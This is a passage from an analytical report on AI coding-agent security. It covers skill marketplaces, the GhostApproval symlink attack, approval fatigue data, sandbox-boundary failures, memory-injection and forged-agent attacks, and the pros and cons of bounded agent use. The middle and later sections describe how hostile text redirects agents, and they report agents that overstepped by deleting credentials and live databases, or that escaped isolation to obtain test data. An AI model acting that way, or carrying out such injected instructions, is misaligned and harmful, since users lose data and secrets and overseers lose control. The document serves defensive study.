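An attack that works in a test may be rare in practice, so Wang and colleagues examined how ordinary skills behave. They installed 633 real skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and SkillsMP and from the agents' official repositories. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), content from the skill followed one of the paths that the vulnerabilities rely on.

Legitimate skills use the same paths an attacker would, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of skills are malicious. A skill that converts images, for example, may have to supply a command to do its job. Developers therefore can't simply close these paths. The researchers also made small changes to 15 of the skills that had used them and turned those skills into complete attacks, including ones that stole credentials or connected the agent to an attacker's MCP server. They selected these 15 for the purpose,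 so the result doesn't show how many others would have worked.

For prevalence, the study cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who identified 157 malicious skills in circulation. This count shows that the threat is real, but estimating the share of skills that are malicious also requires knowing how many skills the search covered and how many malicious ones it missed. A user's risk also depends on how often malicious skills are installed, because a registry could contain hundreds that nobody uses or a single one that everybody uses.

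AIR's earlier projects illustrate how much a skill's popularity matters. The company says it built a malicious skill that spread and gave it control of more than 26,000 agents. It also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. The 925 can't be added to the 157, because a hijacked skill's new controller may not have changed its contents. AIR sells a product for this problem, and its figures would be more useful with an independent check.

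### What each defence can establish

Four common defences answer different questions about an extension, and none answers all of them.

| Defence | Who published it? | Is it the reviewed version? | What can it do? | Can it change later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Yes, if the user knows whose key it is | Only if the reviewer signed it | No | The key's holder can sign a new version |
| Review | Only if the reviewer checks | No, unless something ties the installed copy to the review | Partly, by predicting its behaviour | No |
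| Pinning, with a check after download | No | Yes, if the pin names the reviewed version | No | The installed files can't, but a remote server can |
| Restricted permissions | No | No | Yes | It can, but within the same limits |

A digital signature shows that whoever holds a certain key approved these exact files, but not whether that person is honest. The finance skill's author could have signed it, and pinning would have preserved the malicious version. Restricting the agent's permissions would not have helped either, since the user installed the malware by hand. Of the four defences, only review could have stopped that attack, and only if the reviewer had questioned the prerequisite.

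In Plugin4Shell, by contrast, even a perfect review would not have stopped the user from receiving different code, because the agents didn't compare what they installed with what the reviewer had approved. Signing also protects users only if the agent verifies the signature.

Organisations can also make some of these decisions for their users. GitHub says an organisation can set which plugins and marketplaces are enabled in Copilot CLI, and that employees can't override those settings on their own machines. The settings don't limit what an approved plugin can do.

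Of the four defences, only restricted permissions still limit the damage when the others fail, but they are hard to apply to a single skill. A phone can give each app its own permissions because each app runs separately. But a skill's text is mixed with everything else in the model's context, and the resulting tool call carries no record of which text caused it. Some platforms use a skill's origin only to loosen controls. For example, OpenClaw has a setting that lets any program bundled with an installed skill run without the user's approval.

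Wang and colleagues recommend that skills declare what they need at installation, that platforms keep track of a skill's origin until a tool runs, and that all routes to a sensitive operation pass through the same check. Tracking origin is the hardest, because the model may combine a skill's instructions with the user's in one command. A cruder but more easily enforced rule would limit the rest of the session, once the agent loads a skill, to the permissions that the skill declared and the user accepted. The bookkeeper's agent could then sort bank statements but not email them, even if a later version of the plugin contained instructions to do so. The bookkeeper would have to start a new session to send the results to a client.

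## What an approval prompt or sandbox must guarantee

Many of the repairs described so far add an approval prompt before risky actions or keep the agent in a sandbox. A product can have both features and still fail to provide the guarantee that each is meant to give. An approval prompt should ensure that an action happens only if the user has agreed to it. A sandbox should ensure that certain things can't happen at all, whatever the user or the model decides.

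An approval is meaningful only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The prompt describes what the action will really do.
- The prompt appears before the action has any effect.
- The description covers the consequences that the platform could foresee.
- Untrusted material can't shape the description.
- Prompts are rare enough for people to read them.

### GhostApproval

On July 8, 2026, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed *GhostApproval*, an attack on six coding assistants that relies on symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a program that writes to the link normally changes whatever is at that location. Attackers have misused such links for decades.

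The attacker puts a symbolic link in a project, names it like an ordinary settings file and adds setup instructions for the agent to edit it. A developer who asks the agent to set up the project sees, at most, a request for a small change inside the project folder. In Wiz's tests, the agents followed the link and changed files elsewhere on the computer, including one that controls who can log in remotely.

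| Assistant | What went wrong | Status at disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | It wrote first, then offered an undo button | Fixed in June or earlier, through language server 1.69.0 |
| Claude Code | The prompt named only the link | Newer versions warn about the real destination |
| Cursor | The preview of the change named only the link | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | The prompt named only the link | Fixed in May |
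| Windsurf | It wrote first, then offered "accept" and "reject" | No fix |
| Augment | It read and wrote files with no prompt at all | No fix |

Wiz sells a product that detects such writes. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz's praise for Google's response isn't independent. But the flaws in Amazon Q and Cursor also have official records.

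The US government's vulnerability database differs from Wiz's account of Cursor. According to its entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor did try to work out the real destination before writing. If that failed, which an attacker could cause, Cursor wrote to the original path without approval. SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* credits another company, Cato Networks, with reporting the same CVE, which may explain the difference. A platform that can't determine where a write will end up should refuse it, much as OpenClaw now refuses commands it can't identify.

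The accounts of Claude Code also conflict. Anthropic told Wiz that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report, yet Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onward warn the user before writing to sensitive files, but the fix may not have reached the whole product. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news report from November, describes a researcher's claim that Claude Code's extension for Visual Studio Code still hid a link's destination in its approval prompt.

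Wiz recommends that platforms work out where a write will really go before showing the prompt, warn clearly if the destination is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports that the fix for Amazon Q added a missing check on where links lead. The platform must also write to the destination it displayed, because an attacker might be able to redirect the link while the user is reading the prompt.

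### Approval, workspace trust and undo

Anthropic considered the attack outside its threat model and argued that the user had both trusted the folder and approved the edit. These are separate decisions, and neither authorized what happened.

Users trust a workspace folder before they know what the agent will do there. That trust can reasonably let the project's own settings take effect, but it isn't permission to change files elsewhere on the computer, which is where the link leads. The AWS bulletin distinguishes a flaw that let a project's configuration run commands only after the user trusted the folder from the link flaw, which involved a path outside that folder.

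Windsurf's "accept" and "reject" buttons looked like an approval prompt but worked as an undo, because the new contents were already on the disk. Undo is good enough for a badly written paragraph of documentation, but not if the change takes effect at once, as with Kiro's tool-server settings, or if an attacker has already logged in with a key the agent added.

### Consequences the prompt leaves out

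An approval prompt can show the exact command without making its effects clear to the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. Some commands were too complicated to interpret. Others were short and looked routine, such as a command to run a setup script, but approving that command authorised everything in the script.

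A platform cannot predict everything a script will do, but it can foresee that the script may do anything its permissions allow. It should therefore either tell the user that or run the script under tighter limits.

Approvals can also last longer than users realise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that Copilot CLI and Codex let users either approve one action or grant broader permission for a session or longer. Users who grant the broader permission approve later commands without seeing them.

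Automated reviewers also have trouble with consequences. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested this reviewer on 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request isn't consent to overwrite the project's history.

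A refusal should apply to the effect of a command, not just the command itself. Agents are built to try another way when something fails, and *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that this can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action itself. Claude Code tells the model not to work around a refusal by the automated reviewer, but the model might ignore that instruction. The platform therefore also enforces a limit, returning control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

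### Who supplies the description

In GhostApproval, the attacker controlled the part of the prompt that described the change to the user, because the prompt repeated a link name the attacker had chosen.

The model often had better information than the approval prompt showed. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the file as a link to something sensitive, but the prompt to approve the edit showed only the file's harmless-looking name. The operation itself is still a safer source for the prompt than the model, because the attacker's instructions are also in the model's context and could lead it to write a falsely reassuring explanation. The platform should take the destination of a write from the operating system and the recipient of an email from its address field. If the platform also shows the model's explanation, it should label that text as the model's.

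Anthropic uses a similar rule for its automated reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier tool calls. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps most hostile text out of the reviewer's input. But the reviewer also lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

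Even a well-written approval prompt can stop only the actions that trigger it. Of the TrustProbe attacks repeated under strict approval settings, about a third still worked.

### What a sandbox must cover

A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt, so it still works when the user is tired or absent.

How well a sandbox contains an attack depends on what happens to the agent's output. Suppose a sandboxed agent can write only inside a project folder, and every night a build server runs a script from that folder with the company's release credentials. If hostile text leads the agent to add an attacker's commands to the script, the build server will run them with those credentials, even though the agent never left its sandbox.

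A sandbox's boundary must therefore include every program outside it that later opens or runs the agent's output. Each such program must either work under the same limits as the agent or treat the output as untrusted. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), July 2026 research by Pillar Security, which sells a related product, describes boundary failures in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Nearly all of them involved a trusted program outside the sandbox that later used something the agent had written.

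The program outside the sandbox may even be part of the same product. According to Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, commands inside Claude Code's sandbox could create links to places outside the project, and an unsandboxed part of Claude Code then followed those links when it wrote files. Both parts needed the same rule about where files could be written.

Meeting the condition requires a list of the programs that use the project's files. This list can be long on a developer's computer, where it may include the editor, its extensions, Git, test tools and background services. Protected paths help. The programs can also be run in the sandbox, though some need access that the sandbox is meant to block.

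Even a sound sandbox doesn't control how an agent uses the access it has. An agent allowed to send email can still send the wrong file. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation. Users who tire of this work may turn the sandbox off.

### Approval fatigue

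Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining approval prompts after seeing many of them. Recent measurements provide evidence of it, though the largest study comes from a company with an interest in the result.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the prompt for an ordinary command was replaced partway through a coding session with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

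Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, who may have differed in more than the number of prompts they had seen. None of the testers' own files were at risk in the test environment, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

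Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real but notes that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models even without the reviewer, so the test could show little about how much protection the reviewer added.

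Independent survey evidence also suggests approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers who review code carefully therefore don't necessarily review approvals carefully. Code review can't replace careful approval, because an agent may read a secret file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

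Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The sample was not representative and people reported their own habits, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

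Fatigue also leads people to turn off prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks. Platforms should be wary of treating repeated approval as a preference, because *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

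### Fewer prompts or more

An approval prompt stops a dangerous action only if the action triggers one and the user refuses. If q is the share of dangerous actions that trigger a prompt and r is the share of those prompts that users refuse, the share stopped is q × r.

If a platform asks about every action, q is 1, but r was about 5% late in the sessions Anthropic studied, so users would stop about 5% of dangerous actions. A platform that asked less often would do better if this kept r at the early-session rate of 17% and the platform still asked about at least 30% of dangerous actions. This assumes that r fell because of the number of prompts. Even if the platform asked about every dangerous action and r stayed at 17%, prompts alone would stop only 17% of those actions.

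One experiment gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Some participants approved every action individually, some saw only the actions that a model referred to them, and some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

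| Design | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User writes rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user and removed eight routine prompts, but participants still approved nearly half of the seven. Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved more of the unrequested actions than the other groups. A selection effect could explain part of that higher approval rate, because "never" rules removed prompts that their authors would probably have refused. But this group also blocked the smallest share of the unrequested actions overall.

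Yan's results don't settle the question for coding agents. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50. The unrequested actions also weren't attacks, and some were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved.

The wording and subject of approval prompts may matter as much as how many there are. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous step, since they may be objecting to a plan's design and not its safety. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which a user approves one plan instead of each step. This is a security control only if the platform prevents the agent from departing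 from the plan, because the agent may read hostile text after the user approves the plan.

The same paper describes another way to place prompts, which Codex uses. Actions inside the sandbox run without a prompt, and the platform prompts the user only when an action needs to cross the sandbox boundary. This works only if the sandbox meets its own condition. If an editor outside the sandbox will run a file that the agent can freely change, the write needed approval, but the user never saw a prompt for it.

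In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Prompts at these points could show the action's real destination, who else it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. A fixed block is better than a prompt for actions that no legitimate task requires, such as sending credentials to an unknown address, and for changes to the agent's own permission files.

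## Autonomy, memory and standing access

An approval prompt is useful only if someone is there to answer it, but many agents now run overnight, on a schedule or with prompts turned off. An agent's autonomy is the set of consequential actions it can complete without a new human decision. An action is consequential if it changes, spends or discloses something that matters to someone.

A decision is fresh if the person makes it about the action at hand. Having trusted a folder earlier or approved a type of command for a whole session doesn't count. Approval by a second model doesn't count either, so Claude Code's auto mode increases the agent's autonomy even though it blocks many dangerous commands. A sandbox that reliably blocks an action reduces autonomy because the agent can't complete that action.

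### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can work out how to do, and permission is what its tools and credentials allow it to do. An agent might be able to write a convincing payment request but have no access to the payment system. If it has access but a clerk must confirm each payment, it has permission without autonomy.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers systems that can do damage when a model's output is wrong, whatever caused the error. It lists three root causes: excessive functionality (the agent has tools it doesn't need), excessive permissions (its tools have too much access to other systems), and excessive autonomy (the agent can take high-impact actions without confirmation).

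OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email but can also send messages. A hostile email gets it to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by using a tool that can only read mail, by giving the assistant read-only access to the mail account, or by reducing only its autonomy, so that the user must press "send" on every draft.

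Suppose a hotel's agent can issue refunds of up to €200. One night, an attacker sends 40 fake complaints, and the agent treats them all as real. Its permissions are the same in each row below.

| What the agent can do alone | Most the hotel can lose by morning |
|---|---|
| Draft refunds for a clerk to approve | Nothing |
| Pay refunds of up to €50 and refer larger ones | €2,000 |
| Pay any refund of up to €200 | €8,000 |

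In the first row, the hotel could still lose money if the clerk approves the drafts without checking them. In the last row, a limit of five automatic refunds a night would reduce the maximum loss to €1,000. OWASP recommends such rate limits to contain damage and give people time to notice a problem, but not to prevent it.

### Problem-solving that leads to an attack

People delegate tasks partly so they don't have to deal with every error. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. Hall and Engelbrecht work for 0DIN, a Mozilla team that runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems and sells security services.

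In one demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. The project looked ordinary, but its software would not start and displayed an error message with a setup command to run first. Claude Code ran the command, which started a script that fetched text from an internet record controlled by an attacker and executed it. The attacker gained control of the computer with the developer's access, including to any keys stored there.

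The final command wasn't in the project, so no reviewer could have found it there, and the attacker could change it at any time without editing the project. Hall and Engelbrecht also claim that the repository contained no malicious code, but this understates the problem with the setup script, which ran whatever an outside server returned. A careful reviewer could have objected to the script without knowing what the server would send.

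The attack didn't require the model to mistake a stranger's text for its user's instructions, although Hall and Engelbrecht call it indirect prompt injection. The user wanted a working project, and the setup command was a documented step towards one. A model that resisted every injected instruction might still have run it. A developer setting up the project by hand might have run it too, but the agent removed the point at which a person might have stopped to read the script.

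Hall and Engelbrecht think agents should show users everything a setup command will run, including scripts and anything those scripts fetch. Showing a script is straightforward, but showing what it fetches is harder because a server could return harmless text when the platform checks and a hostile command when the script runs. The platform would therefore have to save what it showed the user and run only that copy.

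Other defences don't require anyone to predict what the script will do. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) recommends restricted accounts, sandboxes, network controls and keeping secrets away from the agent. With these in place, the same script might still run, but it would have no keys to steal and might not be able to reach the attacker.

### Instructions that persist in memory

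The setup attack began with a single task, but an attacker who can write to an agent's memory can also affect later tasks. In September 2024, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* described such an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a malicious page or document, hidden instructions made it save a new memory. ChatGPT loaded that memory into every new conversation, where it made the app send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server as part of the web address of an invisible image.

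When a researcher reported in May 2024 that outside text could create false memories in ChatGPT, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. The researcher demonstrated the complete attack in June, and OpenAI released a fix in September. The fix blocked the route the attack used to send data out of the app, but a web page could still cause ChatGPT to save a memory.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the idea of a trusted computing base to this case. ChatGPT used its memories as a trusted record of the user's preferences, so outside text should not have been able to change them. Amp and Kiro had a similar flaw, because they let the model edit their permission settings.

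The 2024 attack no longer works, but attackers can still target memory. SecurityWeek reported in January 2026 that the security company Radware had altered ChatGPT's long-term memory to make an attack persist. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Radware reported the problem to OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. Radware's *ZombieAgent* notes that ChatGPT's memory is on unless the user turns it off.

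Some ordinary businesses use the same method for advertising. Microsoft (2026), which sells tools for detecting this method, examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. It found 31 companies using 50 different prompts designed to make an assistant remember the company, for example as a trusted source. The companies hid many of these prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and notes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

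Saving a memory may not look consequential, because its effects come later, when the user may have forgotten the page that caused them. Embrace The Red advises users to review their stored memories regularly, but this works only if they recognise a false one. A platform could also record where each memory came from, as OpenClaw already does with messages between agents for a similar reason. It could also ask the user before saving a memory that draws on outside text, but the extra prompts would add to approval fatigue.

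### AgentForger and scheduled agents

A false memory has no effect until the user starts another conversation, but a standing agent can act while the user is away. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that can run on a schedule and use connected apps. By default, they need human approval before they change or send anything. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, whoever builds the agent can change that setting.

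Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes how an attacker could create such an agent in someone else's account. Users build workspace agents by describing what they want in a chat. A link to the builder could include this description, which the page submitted automatically when it opened. The attack required an employee to click the attacker's link while logged in to ChatGPT. The employee also needed access to workspace agents and at least one connected account, such as email or Slack.

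In Zenity's test, one click made the builder create the agent, attach accounts the employee had already connected, turn off approval for sending email, publish the agent and schedule it to run every five minutes. The builder also started a preview, which acted on the real accounts. On each scheduled run, the agent looked for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and sent back the results. The results described in Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* included a map of the organisation, an employee list with pay details and a password found in Slack. The agent also sent colleagues a phishing message in the employee's name.

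The first root cause was a defect. It was a variant of cross-site request forgery, a long-known web flaw in which a link or page makes a user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Zenity reported it on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the description.

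The second cause is closer to feature abuse. The builder was meant to let users change approval settings, but the text describing an agent could also turn off that agent's approvals. Zenity and The Decoder mention no change to this behavior. Removing the link closed the known attack route, but an attacker who found another way to put text into the builder might still be able to turn off approvals. A safer builder would make the user change such settings by hand, like Kiro, through a control that the model can't operate.

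Zenity's press release *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) states that every organisation using workspace agents with connected accounts was exposed until the fix. An attacker still had to get an employee to click, and Zenity describes its own tests, not attacks on real companies. Zenity also sells security for agents, so it has an interest in presenting the danger as widespread.

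Platforms could make schedules expire unless the user renews them, which would eventually stop a forged agent that nobody had noticed. But an agent that runs every five minutes would run 2,016 times before a weekly expiry, so the expiry would do little to prevent theft. The default approval setting would have been more useful in this case, because the agent would have had to ask the employee before emailing its results to the attacker.

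### Overreach with no attacker

An agent can also do more than its user wants when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The paper defines an overeager action as one that the user didn't authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads sensitive data.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, whereas a cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

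The researchers tested each candidate scenario with three scripted behaviours, from cautious to overeager. They kept a scenario only if the agent could complete the task without overstepping and the overeager script did something forbidden that the cautious one didn't. This left 500. They ran about 7,500 tests on these with four coding agents and six models, without permission checks. They recorded the agents' commands, internal tool calls and file changes, and used fixed rules to identify overeager actions. The table shows the share of tests with at least one such action, for the three models they tested on all four agents.

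| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so the platform can greatly affect how a model behaves. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues. This caution did not appear to stop OpenHands from finishing its work, since it completed 74.8% of its tasks, compared with 69.9% to 73.5% for the other platforms. However, the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, which may have made its results look better.

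The rates don't show how often agents overreach in everyday work, because every scenario contained something to get wrong. The rules also flagged too many runs as overeager. When a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged runs were not overeager, though the rules had missed no overeager runs. All the errors involved one type of scenario.

In a separate experiment, Qu and colleagues tested whether stating the authorised scope in the prompt made Claude Code less overeager. They gave it 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included that statement. Removing it increased the overeager rate from 0% to 17.1% with GLM 4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In a broader test with GLM 4.6, which also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

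Stating the scope is therefore worthwhile, but the benefit may be small, and users can't list everything an agent should leave alone. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that the agent may be responding to the stated scope instead of inferring limits from the task. If so, a test that states the scope in every prompt could make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use.

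The survey found only this one paper measuring overreach, so the evidence is limited. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up designed to elicit overreach, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Qu and colleagues also cite real losses from a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased the live database of the company PocketOS in 2026.

### Why the same limits help with both

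A limit on what an agent can do works regardless of why the agent attempts a forbidden action. If the folder in the tidying task had held no credentials, or if the agent had been unable to delete them, neither an overeager clean-up nor a hostile instruction could have destroyed the only copy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise argues that security requirements should apply whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, a model error or misaligned objectives.

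Attackers generally test an agent's limits more severely than accidental overreach does, because they can choose the most damaging action and keep looking for gaps. Stating the agent's scope in the prompt may prevent some accidental overreach, but an attacker can add text that contradicts it. A permission that the platform enforces can stop both the accidents and the attacks.

An agent may look for gaps in its restrictions even without an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in OpenAI's internal evaluations in which agents running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure. They compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, the model was trying to obtain test data during a performance test. Companies therefore have reason to enforce strict limits on agents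 even when they expect no attackers.

### The case against agents that read untrusted data

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that some agents should not be used even with such limits. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on checking unfamiliar open-source code for security problems, a task that companies advertise. Instructions hidden in the material led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine.

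AI Now argues that models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, and that this limitation is inherent in their architecture. It therefore advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including its own host machine. It gives the same advice for agents whose output enters an automated process without being checked or informs safety-critical decisions.

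AI Now accepts that limiting autonomy can reduce opportunities for attack, but doubts that this can fully solve a problem that comes from the model's design. It doesn't think human oversight is enough either, because people under time pressure tend to defer to the machine or tire of prompts. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports this concern.

The argument is persuasive for a power grid, where a single successful attack could be intolerable and attackers can keep trying. It is less persuasive as a general rule. The model's weakness is a good reason not to rely on it for security, but sandboxes and restricted credentials don't depend on the model. Those controls can fail too, as Pillar Security's sandbox escapes show, but developers can find and fix the faults.

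AI Now's rule would also exclude much of the work people use coding agents for, because these agents read text written by strangers whenever they open the documentation for an outside library. Security teams would have to examine suspicious code without agents that can run it, which would probably be slower.

### The case for bounded use

Teams can keep using agents but limit the damage they can do. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team that had not done this. Three developers had turned off approval prompts in environments that held credentials for live databases, and two of the agents deleted tables from live systems while debugging. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, and they have not released the underlying records.

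The deletions did no harm because the tables were temporary and the developers had planned to rebuild them. But nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table. Salomon and colleagues treat this lasting combination of settings and access as a vulnerability in its own right. They propose making access to live databases read-only by default, granting more only when a task needs it, and requiring separate authorisation before an agent changes a database's structure.

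Bounded use relies mainly on narrow tasks, short-lived credentials and reversible actions.

| Limit | Benefit | Cost | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | The agent can reach only what the task needs | Someone must define the task, and the agent may have to stop and ask for more access | Harm within the task, such as running a hostile setup script |
| Short-lived credentials | Stolen or forgotten access expires | The company needs a system to issue them, and long jobs may stop partway | Theft before they expire |
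| Reversible actions | People can restore lost or changed data | Storing old versions takes space, and delaying deletion slows work | Disclosure of secrets |

Reversibility also depends on keeping backups where the agent can't delete them. In the PocketOS case, the agent erased the backup along with the database because both were on the same storage volume.

Credentials can also stay outside the agent. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, describes OneCLI, an open-source gateway that adds a secret to an authorised request only as the request leaves the agent's environment. Hostile text can't make the agent reveal a secret it doesn't have, but it could still lead the agent to send a harmful request that the gateway allows.

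Stricter limits can make an agent much less useful. According to the newsletter Newsroom Test (*OpenAI Locks Down Agents, a Universal Memory Standard Emerges, Meta's AI Breach*, 2026), ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode turns off live web browsing, deep research and agent mode, and OpenAI doesn't promise complete protection even then.

The two positions differ most clearly on an agent that runs unfamiliar code on a disposable machine with no secrets or network access. AI Now's rule forbids this, but bounded use seems reasonable because an attacker would normally gain only a machine that its owner is about to erase. The owner would still have to treat the agent's report as untrusted. AI Now's caution is better justified for an unattended agent that reads messages from the public and controls a water pump. The agent needs access to the pump for its task, even a short-lived credential works while the agent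 is running, and contaminated water can't be recovered after people drink it.

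## When an abused feature counts as a vulnerability

Both the vendor of an agent platform and the company that uses it can limit what an agent does. When an attack succeeds, they may disagree about whose limit failed. Calling the problem a vulnerability in the product usually means the vendor has to fix it and tell customers. Otherwise, customers may have to find and fix it themselves.

### CVEs, weakness classes and threat models

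A CVE identifies one disclosed flaw in a particular product. If a hospital learns that CVE-2026-50549 affects versions of Cursor before 3.0, it can search its computers for those versions and update them.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of kinds of mistake. Wiz places GhostApproval, in which approval prompts showed a link's name but not its real destination, in two of its classes: CWE-61, for programs that follow symbolic links to places they shouldn't, and CWE-451, for interfaces that misrepresent critical information. A weakness class helps developers look for a known mistake, but it doesn't establish that a particular product contains it.

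A threat model is a vendor's account of which attacks its product should withstand and which it leaves to the user. If a bicycle lock's maker says clearly that it resists bolt cutters but not power saws, a thief who saws through it hasn't exposed a defect. OpenClaw's threat model similarly excludes attacks that consist only of prompt injection.

Threat models influence which problems receive CVEs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability partly by whether it allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The vendor writes the explicit policy, so fewer problems violate it when the threat model is narrow. The implicit policy could still cover protections that users could reasonably expect but the vendor never promised.

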